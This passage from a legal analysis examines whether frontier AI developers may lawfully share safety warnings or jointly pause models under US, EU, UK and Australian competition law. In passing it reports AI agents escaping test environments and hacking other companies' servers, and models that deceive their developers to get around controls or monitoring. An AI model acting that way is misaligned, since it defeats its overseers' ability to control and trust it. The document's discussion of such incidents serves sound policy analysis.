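Recent presidents have read "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes official findings that electricity transmission lines and natural gas capacity are essential to national defense. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition". These findings supported subsidies under a different part of the Act, so they don't settle what section 708 allows. But they suggest that a willing president would find a way to include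 AI.

A section 708 agreement only has to "help provide for the national defense", so it does not have to increase production of anything. A plaintiff might object that this one doesn't, and the objection would have been strong before 2009, when agreements had to develop preparedness programs and expand productive capacity. Congress removed that language. The 1981 regulations still contain it, but a regulation can't override the statute.

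The Attorney General's finding is a bigger obstacle. If developers can already share most warnings lawfully, it is hard to argue that the government needs a special agreement for the same purpose. Lehane's statement that OpenAI needs no waiver would count against such an agreement. The best argument for an agreement is that it could cover information that is risky to share under ordinary antitrust law, such as an unreleased model's score and stage of training. Section 708 is the only mechanism discussed so far that could give A a complete defense for sharing its model's stage of training, if the agreement expressly allowed it.

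The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of the industry or the relevant part of it. Three leading developers might not be enough, so the sponsor would probably have to invite some smaller ones.

The companies also can't start the process, because the defense applies only to an agreement that the president or a delegated official initiates. An administration that dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" may have little interest in initiating one, although an agreement limited to safety warnings would give them much less. No section 708 agreement on AI safety appears to exist. The procedure is much more burdensome than the notice to the Justice Department that the Schiff-Banks bill would require.

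### Can mandatory reports reach competitors?

When a law requires A to report a finding, A does not make an agreement with anyone by reporting it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords argued that a city's rent controls amounted to price fixing. The Court disagreed because the city alone had imposed the limits and the landlords merely had to obey them. The practical question is whether a mandatory report would reach B and C.

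California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and the three test cases fit it unevenly:

- The *evaluation result* is not an incident. However, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, so B and C would eventually learn something about it.
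- The *incident* probably does not qualify, because the law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- The *misalignment finding* might qualify. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not provide for sending them to competitors, and it exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes identifying details. B might learn from the summary that models had deceived their developers, but probably not which training method was at fault, and the information could be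 a year old.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It too sends reports to the state and gives competitors no right to see them.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also report serious cybersecurity breaches, so A's escaped agent is more likely to be reportable in Europe than in California. The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. It could probably still publish a general warning that identified neither A nor its methods, but the Act does not require it to warn other developers. (European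 competition rules would apply separately to anything the companies told each other.)

All three laws therefore do more to inform governments than to inform competitors. Public disclosure currently informs competitors faster. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each announced that models got out of test environments, and any competitor could read those announcements.

Reporting duties can also discourage voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report. Companies may also fear what the government will do with a finding. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress. After that, a developer might hesitate to tell officials that its next model could help someone make a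 weapon.

### Government testers as go-betweens

Government testing is a more promising route because officials can pass on the useful part of a finding without revealing its source. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement under which the three companies give the government early versions of their models for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test before release. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models that developers voluntarily provide.

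Suppose A gives its weapons-planning test to the US center. The center runs the test on B's and C's models and tells each company only its own result. B learns whether its model is dangerous, which is what it most needs to know, but does not learn A's score or how far A's training has progressed. The same method could work for the misalignment finding if A supplied a test for hidden aims. The method would work only for companies that give the center access to their models, and the center would need enough staff to run the tests quickly.

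No statute specifies which findings either institute may pass to competitors. That depends mainly on its agreements with the developers and on general confidentiality law. In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so the center should get A's permission before passing on A's test. If A wants the center to act quickly, it should give that permission in advance.

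A newer federal program is harder to assess. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials finished it by August 1 but did not publish it, and a coalition was still asking for its release on September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*), so it is unclear whether officials who discover a danger in A's model may warn B. Officials reportedly keep the models in high-security environments and log all access (Fortune, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), which suggests they would be cautious about passing on details.

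The same order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. According to CGTN (2026), it is meant to find software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. A could use it to report the weakness that let its agent into another company's servers, and B and C could receive the fix without any contact with A. The biological weapons result and the misalignment finding are not software vulnerabilities in the usual sense, so A would probably have to take those to the government's model testers instead.

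## Would an exchange protected in the United States be lawful in Europe and Britain?

An exchange that US law protects could still be illegal in Europe and Britain. Both apply their own competition law to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets, and the leading American developers sell there. A one-sided disclosure is also more likely to violate European law than US law. But European law lets companies defend an exchange by proving that consumers benefit, and protection from a disaster might count as a benefit.

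### Why US protection stops at the border

The closest precedent is the *Wood Pulp* case (1988). Producers from outside the European Community had coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it, and some of the American producers belonged to an export association that US law exempted from antitrust liability. The European Court of Justice held that European law still applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe. It found no conflict with US law, which allowed such associations but did not require them. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court confirmed that European law also reaches foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe.

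The same answer probably applies to every US mechanism that permits an exchange without requiring it. A, B and C could meet all the conditions of the 2015 cybersecurity sharing act and still have to justify their messages to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $4 billion. National authorities in the EU's member states can enforce the same rules. Private plaintiffs can sue too, but they recover their actual loss plus interest, not treble damages.

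### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is cooperation that falls short of an agreement. An exchange of information can be a concerted practice by itself, according to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a summary of the law for an OECD meeting in June.

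A restriction "by object" is conduct so likely to harm competition that an authority need not prove any effect on the market. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the authority must first examine the content, context and aims of the exchange. The Court has held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim. If an exchange is not restrictive by object, the authority must show that it is likely to have an appreciable negative effect on prices, output, quality, variety or innovation.

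The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors could be a concerted practice. Five Dutch mobile phone companies had met once and discussed cutting what they paid the dealers who sold their subscriptions. The court also applied a presumption that a company that hears such information and stays in the market will take it into account. The fact that A gave only one unsolicited warning would therefore help it less in Europe than in the United States, where the warning would be fairly easy to defend.

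The presumption also creates a problem for B and C. According to the European Union, a company can rebut it by publicly distancing itself from the exchange, for instance by telling the others that it does not want the information, or by reporting the exchange to the authorities. But B does want to know that its model might help someone build a weapon. If A's message also includes a launch date, B would have to object to receiving the date while still acting on the warning.

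The presumption matters only if the information is commercially sensitive, which in Europe means that it can reduce uncertainty about how the market will operate. This category is open-ended and includes costs, capacity, production and strategy. Under the Commission's guidelines, "technical issues relevant to the industry in general" are usually not sensitive. Most of what A needs to say about a test or a faulty training method should fit that description.

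Sending the warning through the Frontier Model Forum would not avoid Article 101. A company can be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that an intermediary would pass on its sensitive information and accepted that risk. The intermediary can also be liable if it knowingly contributes to the companies' anticompetitive aims. Removing A's name reduces the risk, but in a market with a few stable competitors, even combined data may help them coordinate.

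### How carmakers turned technical talks into a cartel

The 2021 car emissions decision is the most useful European precedent for frontier developers because it concerned engineers who met to discuss a technology that protects the public. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system injected a liquid called AdBlue to break down nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Using more AdBlue cleaned the exhaust better but required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

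The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue their cars would use on average. This removed their uncertainty about whether a competitor would clean its exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology to do so was available. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

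This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, and the Commission reduced the fines because the question was new. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardize the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose.

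The permitted work gave every carmaker a common tool, whereas the cartel determined how well each company's cars would perform. A shared weapons-planning test is more like the common tool, because each developer can use it and still compete to build the safest model. An understanding among developers that none will do more than pass the test is much closer to the cartel.

But sharing results might weaken competition even without such an understanding. If B learns that A's next model will barely pass the test, B has less reason to spend money on improving its own. The European Union cites the car emissions decision as an example of an unlawful exchange about "future product characteristics", and the score of an unreleased model could well be one. The developers' best answer is that A reports a danger so that B and C can make their models safer, whereas the carmakers made it easier for each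 other to do less about emissions.

### Does preventing a catastrophe benefit consumers?

Companies can still defend an exchange that restricts competition if they prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. *Efficiencies.* The exchange must produce objective benefits, such as better products or technical progress. A model that does not help terrorists is a better product in a reasonable sense of the term.
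2. *A fair share for consumers.* Consumers' gains must outweigh the harm to competition.
3. *Necessity.* The restriction must not go beyond what the benefits require.
4. *Remaining competition.* The exchange must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The condition about consumers raises the main question of principle, because a pandemic would harm people who have never used an AI model, while competition law normally considers the customers in the affected market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors partly address this in their chapter on sustainability. Under the guidelines, "collective benefits", such as cleaner air, can count if the customers in the market largely overlap with the people who benefit or form part of that group. The customers' share of the benefit must also be large enough to compensate them for the harm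 the agreement causes them.

Protection from a pandemic seems to fit this reasoning well, because A's European subscribers would be among the people protected. The chapter defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, though it does not mention AI. A court could also apply the idea of a collective benefit outside that chapter, because the legal test comes from the treaty, not the guidelines.

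Proving the size of the benefit is harder. Suppose an exchange reduces the chance of a €500 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. The expected benefit is €50 million, and if AI subscribers would have suffered a third of the harm, their share is about €17 million. That would justify an exchange that cost them €10 million in higher prices. But if the true reduction is one in a hundred thousand, their share falls to less than €2 million and the defense fails. Nobody can currently estimate the effect of one warning that precisely.

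Courts are likely to decide many cases on necessity before they reach that calculation. A can usually warn B and C without giving a launch date or a detailed score, so it would struggle to justify sharing those details. The European Union also says that restrictions by object rarely satisfy Article 101(3).

Even so, A is better off than it would be in the United States, where *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to use safety as a justification. The European Union lists several acceptable exchanges that help companies prevent harm. Online marketplaces, for example, may tell each other about sellers of counterfeit goods so that each can protect its own customers. Some exchanges, such as credit registers, work only if they cover most of the market, and the same may be true of a warning about a dangerous training method.

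Companies can also occasionally argue that a restriction is reasonably necessary for a legitimate aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted this argument for a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the rule protected the proper practice of law. An AI standards body might defend a safety rule in the same way. But the Court decided in 2023 that this argument cannot justify a restriction by object, so it would not help developers that swapped launch plans.

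### What the Commission can offer in advance

Companies could once notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an individual exemption. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe abolished these exemptions in 2004, so it has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants from Washington. Companies now assess their own agreements, and the Commission helps them mainly through guidelines, block exemptions and guidance letters.

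The 2023 *guidelines*, which have separate chapters on information exchange and standards, advise companies to limit who can see sensitive information, for example by giving it to a "clean team" that keeps it away from commercial decisions. The law firm VBB (2023) regretted that the Commission did not give more detail about such teams. Frontier developers would need that detail, because the safety staff who receive A's warning may also help decide when B releases its next model.

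The standards chapter is more helpful than the American standards statute because it covers the companies that write a standard as well as the body that publishes it. A standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and other companies can use the standard on fair terms. According to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*, the latest version is more flexible about open participation, which might help a committee that has to keep some test questions secret. Constantin seems to overlook the general rules for standards in calling the sustainability chapter the only soft safe harbor for competitors' standards that Europe has written since 2004.

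The guidelines bind the Commission in practice but not the courts, so a private plaintiff can still argue that an exchange violated Article 101.

The *research block exemption* is binding. It automatically exempts joint research that meets its conditions and runs until June 30, 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal Guidelines* (2023). Its definition of research includes systematic study and technical testing, so it could cover a joint program to study why a training method makes models hide their aims. The exemption's preamble, which Felstead quotes, lists better products, quicker launches and lower prices as the expected benefits to consumers.

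Competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% when they sign the research agreement. Together, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed this limit. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit output. Joint research above the 25% limit is not automatically illegal, but the developers would have to assess for themselves whether it is lawful. If a court found the research lawful, any exchange necessary for it would be lawful too.

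A *guidance letter* is the closest European equivalent of a business review letter. The European Commission has offered guidance on "novel or unresolved questions" since 2004, but Crowell's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* found no letters before 2020. That year, the Commission answered two requests about medical supplies during the pandemic. It relaxed the conditions for issuing letters in 2022 and issued two more on July 9, 2025.

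One of the 2025 letters let port operators jointly buy equipment to make their terminals greener. Each operator had to remain free to buy separately, the group had to cap its pooled demand, and the members could exchange very little sensitive information, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission issues informal guidance on a sustainability agreement*. The letter is valid for five years throughout the European Economic Area. The other letter allowed carmakers to negotiate patent licenses together.

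A, B and C could plausibly ask the European Commission for a guidance letter, since no European court appears to have considered an exchange of dangerous capability findings. They could offer the same limits that they might promise the US Justice Department. But Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* notes that both 2025 projects concerned joint purchasing or licensing and were open to others. A, by contrast, wants to discuss its own products with a small group. A letter also gives no immunity, according to Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law*. National authorities and private plaintiffs could disagree with the Commission's view.

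The Commission has one stronger power, which is to decide formally that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires such a decision. National courts may not contradict that decision. The Commission appears never to have used this power, and companies cannot demand a decision because the Commission must act on its own initiative. A case about preventing a pandemic might be a good first use, though the Commission would still have to find that the exchange meets the legal test.

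### The three test cases in Europe

A can probably share most of the *evaluation result*, because the test itself and the kind of threat it revealed are technical matters that affect the whole industry. Sharing the unreleased model's exact score or stage of training is riskier than it would be in the United States, because a European authority could treat it as a restriction by object and would then not have to prove that prices rose or innovation fell. A's safest course is again to say only that a model crossed the danger threshold.

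The *incident* is the easiest case, for the same reasons as in the United States. The main difficulty may come from the EU's AI Office rather than a competition authority. In October 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these events. A developer under investigation might hesitate to describe the incident to competitors, since investigators could later ask for the message.

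The *misalignment finding* should also be fairly safe, because B and C probably use the same training method, which makes the fault a common technical problem. A should describe the fault and any fix that worked, but not announce what it will do with its next model. Even a public announcement can violate Article 101 if a company uses it to signal its plans to competitors. A can publish the finding, but should not add that it expects its rivals to change their products in the same way.

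In all three cases, A, B and C should also think about developer D, which is not in their group. The European Union warns that an exchange covering most of the market can put outsiders at a disadvantage. Its example is Insurance Ireland, an association that ran a database for detecting fraudulent car insurance claims. Participants held 98% of the market, so a company without access would have found it harder to compete. The Commission objected to how the association controlled access, even though the database had a worthwhile purpose.

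### Britain

Britain's main rule, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, is closely modeled on Article 101 and has an exception with the same four conditions. Since January 2025, the prohibition has also covered agreements made abroad that are likely to have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in Britain. British courts generally follow European decisions from before 2021, such as *T-Mobile Netherlands*, but newer European rulings do not bind them. Britain also has a block exemption for research agreements, with a 25% market share limit for competitors.

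The results for the three test cases should therefore be much the same as in the EU, but the developers would have to satisfy two authorities. In February 2026 the EU and Britain signed an agreement on cooperation in competition cases, according to VBB's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026). It covers how enforcers work together, so a guidance letter from one probably would not bind the other.

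Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the Commission in advising on environmental agreements. Since October 2023 it has had an "open-door policy", under which companies can ask for informal advice on a planned agreement. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies fix the problems it identifies, it promises not to take enforcement action. It can change its mind, but it will not fine companies that gave it all the relevant information. Under the policy, it has advised the Fairtrade Foundation on a plan for supermarkets to buy more Fairtrade products, and WWF on a plan for them to encourage their suppliers to cut emissions.

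The CMA also treats climate agreements more generously than other environmental agreements. It counts benefits to all British consumers, including those who do not buy the product, because climate change threatens everyone. This is a promising model for dangerous capability findings. If the CMA applied it to AI, A could count the protection of the whole British public as a benefit, without estimating how much of it went to subscribers.

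The present policy does not cover AI safety, and extending it would not stop private claims. Such claims are a serious concern in Britain, where one person can sue on behalf of all affected consumers who do not opt out. The CMA's advice, like a business review letter, would also suit a standing program better than an urgent warning.

Britain can also protect companies completely under its own competition law, because a minister can exclude an agreement, or a whole type of agreement, from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 ministers used this power to let supermarkets coordinate during the pandemic and exchange information about stocks, but not about costs or prices. A similar order could let frontier developers exchange warnings but not launch dates. It could also apply to past conduct, which would help a developer that had already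 sent an urgent warning. No such order for AI appears to exist.

### Advance immunity in Australia

In Australia, companies can apply for advance immunity to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which can authorize conduct that might otherwise be illegal if the likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely harm. It can consider any benefit that the community values, so A would not have to present safety as a benefit to competition. An authorization prevents the regulator and private plaintiffs from suing under Australian competition law over the conduct it covers. The regulator consults the public and normally has six months to decide, but it can grant interim protection much sooner, as it did within days for supermarkets in March 2020. It can also impose conditions and keep sensitive documents off its public register. An authorization cannot cover past conduct and has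 no effect in Europe or the United States. Still, the Australian procedure shows that a regulator can grant immunity case by case without a separate statute for each industry.

### What European and British officials have said about AI

European officials have sent mixed signals about safety cooperation. On September 16, 2026, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to invite the main frontier developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also promised closer safety cooperation with Britain, Canada and other countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

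Later that month, the EU's top antitrust official sounded less receptive, saying that competition in AI reduces risk, Law360 reported. The car emissions decision supports this view to some extent, since competition might have given drivers cleaner cars. But the view is a weaker argument against sharing warnings, because B cannot compete to fix a fault it does not know about.

Von der Leyen's invitation does not protect companies that accept it. The European Union states that Article 101 still applies when public authorities merely encourage companies to share information. An exchange falls outside the prohibition only if the law requires it and the companies share no more than the law requires. The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act do not help much, because they require reports to the AI Office, not to competitors.

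Neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have published guidance on which safety findings frontier developers may exchange. The companies may not have asked for any. Constantin observed in September that nobody had asked Brussels for the kind of clearance Amodei was seeking in Washington.

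## When does sharing a finding become an agreement to delay a model?

Sharing a finding becomes an agreement to delay when developers reach an understanding, spoken or not, that one will hold back a model if another does. A warning alone is an exchange of information, which courts judge under the rule of reason. A joint delay limits output, and in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. Under the per se rule, even a short delay is illegal.

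Felstead notes that courts sometimes make exceptions, either because they have little experience with a type of arrangement or because an industry could not offer its product at all without some restraints. The NCAA qualified for the second exception because football teams can't play without agreed rules, but it still lost under the rule of reason. Frontier developers can't easily use that exception, because they already sell models without pausing together. The first fits them better, since no court appears to have judged a safety pause. But it would only get them review under the rule of reason, where *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to justify a restraint on safety grounds.

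### Four ways to pause

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) contains the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, so a developer might have to stop even though its own model has not failed a test. None of them publishes related research. They resume once they have investigated the problem and met certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, which carry very different legal risks.

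*Voluntary pausing* relies on public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern because the developers promise nothing. OpenAI may be a recent example. Fortune reported that it was pausing training for a second time in late September 2026 after its agents again escaped a test environment. But competitors can overtake a company that pauses alone.

In a *pausing agreement*, the developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause. This is the riskiest version because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating) would also prove that the developers had an agreement.

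With a *shared auditor*, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure by that developer or a competitor. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failure would still stop another's work.

Separate contracts may not protect developers much if each one signs because it expects the others to. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema business wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to set minimum ticket prices for cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found that they had agreed with each other, even without direct evidence of discussions between them, because each knew that the plan depended on the rest. A contract would be safer if it required each developer to pause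 only when its own model fails a test. This might achieve much of the same result, since similar models will often fail the same test.

A *legal requirement* to delay removes the problem, because a developer that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone. Amodei asked for something similar in June 2026, when he called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Felstead thinks a statute ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress could also permit a joint delay without requiring one, and the Schiff-Banks bill has a clause on coordinated delay.

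Some commitments involve both a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. The two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

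### How courts infer an agreement

Companies rarely write down an unlawful agreement, so plaintiffs usually ask a court to infer one from the companies' conduct. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that the large regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, relying mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to start the case. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and the phone companies had obvious reasons of their own to avoid competing with each other. The Court also recognized that competitors may act alike because each is responding independently to the same event.

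A's warning could lead B and C to delay separately, since both have learned that their models may be dangerous. But it is also a private communication between competitors shortly before they act, which is evidence the plaintiffs in *Twombly* lacked.

A later case about text-message prices suggests how much such communications matter. The plaintiffs alleged that four mobile phone companies had exchanged price information at trade association meetings and then changed their pricing all at once. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2010 but ruled for the companies in 2015 because the plaintiffs had not found enough evidence of an agreement. B could also win, but only after paying for years of litigation.

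Once the two sides have exchanged documents, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Courts look closely at conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. A delay can look like this, because B loses customers if it waits while C releases a new model, but loses far fewer if C waits too. B therefore needs a reason for waiting that would hold whatever C did. The risk that its model might help someone build a biological weapon is a good reason, since releasing the model could expose B to lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation.

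### When B postpones its release

In the first case, suppose A sends B and C its weapons-planning test three weeks before B plans to release a model. B's model fails the test, so B postpones the release by six weeks to add safeguards. C does much the same a few days later. A plaintiff who learns of A's message will suspect an agreement to delay.

B can protect itself by keeping records from the time of the decision:

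- A's message and every reply to it, to show that nobody discussed release dates
- B's own test results, ideally measured against a danger threshold that B had set before it heard from A
- a memo in which the people responsible explain the delay and say what else they considered
- the conditions for release, which should depend only on B's model.

These records help only if they are accurate. A memo that B's lawyers write after someone sues is unlikely to persuade anyone, and a sentence such as "C will have to wait as well" would badly damage B's defense. That defense is stronger if the staff who talk to A have no say in the timing of B's release.

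What B says to the others matters as much as what it does:

| What B does after the warning | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| Tests its model, delays it and tells nobody outside the company | An independent response |
| Announces the delay and the reason to its customers | Probably independent, unless B hints that others should follow |
| Privately tells A and C its new release date | Evidence of an agreement, and a risky exchange in itself |
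| Offers to wait if C waits too, and C accepts | An agreement to limit output |

If developer A shares a finding and also proposes that everyone delay their models, its message could be treated as an invitation to collude. If its rival B says nothing and then delays, *Interstate Circuit* gives a plaintiff a good argument that B accepted. B should reply that it will make its own decision, and then record its own reasons for whatever it does. A could face an FTC case even if both competitors refuse, because the agency has brought cases over invitations that nobody accepted.

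### The carmakers and the smog devices

In the 1960s, American carmakers faced a similar accusation over their cooperation on pollution control. The federal government had encouraged them to develop the technology together, according to Time. But in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold it back. The suit became known as the "smog conspiracy" case, according to the history website Pop History Dig.

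One of the devices fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and the other carmakers could use it without paying royalties. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. All of them installed it on their 1963 models, but the Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely claimed that fitting new exhaust controls to all 1966 models was "technologically impossible," and had relented only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. Frontier developers now say something similar about antitrust law and safety.

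The government never had to prove its case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, and the parties settled after eight months of negotiation. Several states, cities and counties tried to join the case to claim treble damages. They wanted a trial or an admission of liability, but the carmakers refused to admit liability, and the court approved the settlement anyway in October 1969.

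Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court for permission to bring their own suit, as State of Washington et al.'s *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) records. In the private litigation *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. No court appears to have found that the carmakers agreed to wait that year.

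As well as restricting delay, the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), banned agreements to delay installing devices or to restrict each company's choice of dates, but allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The carmakers also had to give the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about their research. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers withhold related research during a pause, could attract the department's attention for the same reason.

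If frontier developers agreed to delay a dangerous product, their agreement would have the same form as the one alleged against the carmakers, because in both cases competitors would be deciding together when customers get something new. The developers would be more sympathetic defendants than the carmakers, who allegedly delayed a safety device. The settlement also suggests a practical reason to keep warnings separate from any talk of delay, since developers that settled a case about a joint pause might have to stop exchanging findings too.

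### The lawsuit over the 2026 slowdown

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, according to Felstead. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. In it, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

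Amodei then published his essay on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. The four subscribers filed their complaint on September 18 in federal court in northern California. According to Huamani, they allege that the coordination began to take shape with the July statement and that most of it happened on September 12. They want to represent paying subscribers to the four services nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California.

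These are allegations, and no court has found that the companies agreed to anything. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the developers' own explanation of why they need to act together. If a company has said that competition stops it from slowing down alone, and it then slows down at the same time as its competitors, a court could reasonably ask whether an agreement explains the change. The plaintiffs can also point to OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a private channel between the companies.

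But endorsing a proposal is not a promise to carry it out, and the public statements do not appear to have set dates, limits or a way to check compliance. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought the important conversations were still to come. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start building public confidence. A plaintiff could read this as willingness to go ahead without legal protection, though Altman did not say that OpenAI would delay a model.

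The plaintiffs might cite OpenAI's reported training pause later that month as the first step in carrying out the agreement, but the escape of OpenAI's agents gave the company an obvious reason to pause on its own.

Press reports do not specify what relief the plaintiffs want. The Clayton Act would let them seek treble damages and an order against any joint slowdown. To win damages, they would have to prove that an agreement had already made their subscriptions less valuable, but a threatened loss can be enough for an order. No ruling appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including messages about the safety talks.

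## Would a new exemption close the gap, and should there be one?

The Schiff-Banks bill would close most of the gap. It would give A a defense for sending nearly everything in the three test cases, and would not require a contract or government approval. It would also let A, B and C agree to delay their models, which is a much larger change to antitrust law. Most public criticism of an exemption concerns that kind of delay, so the case for protecting warnings is stronger than the controversy makes it seem.

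### What the bill would allow

The bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, contains two exemptions, and both depend on a list of six "covered" risks. A covered risk is the potential for one of the following to happen at any stage from a model's development to its release:

1. *Foreign misuse.* China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distills, weaponizes or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
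2. *Weapons.* AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. *Critical infrastructure.* AI disrupts a system such as the power grid, with a significant effect on security or public health.
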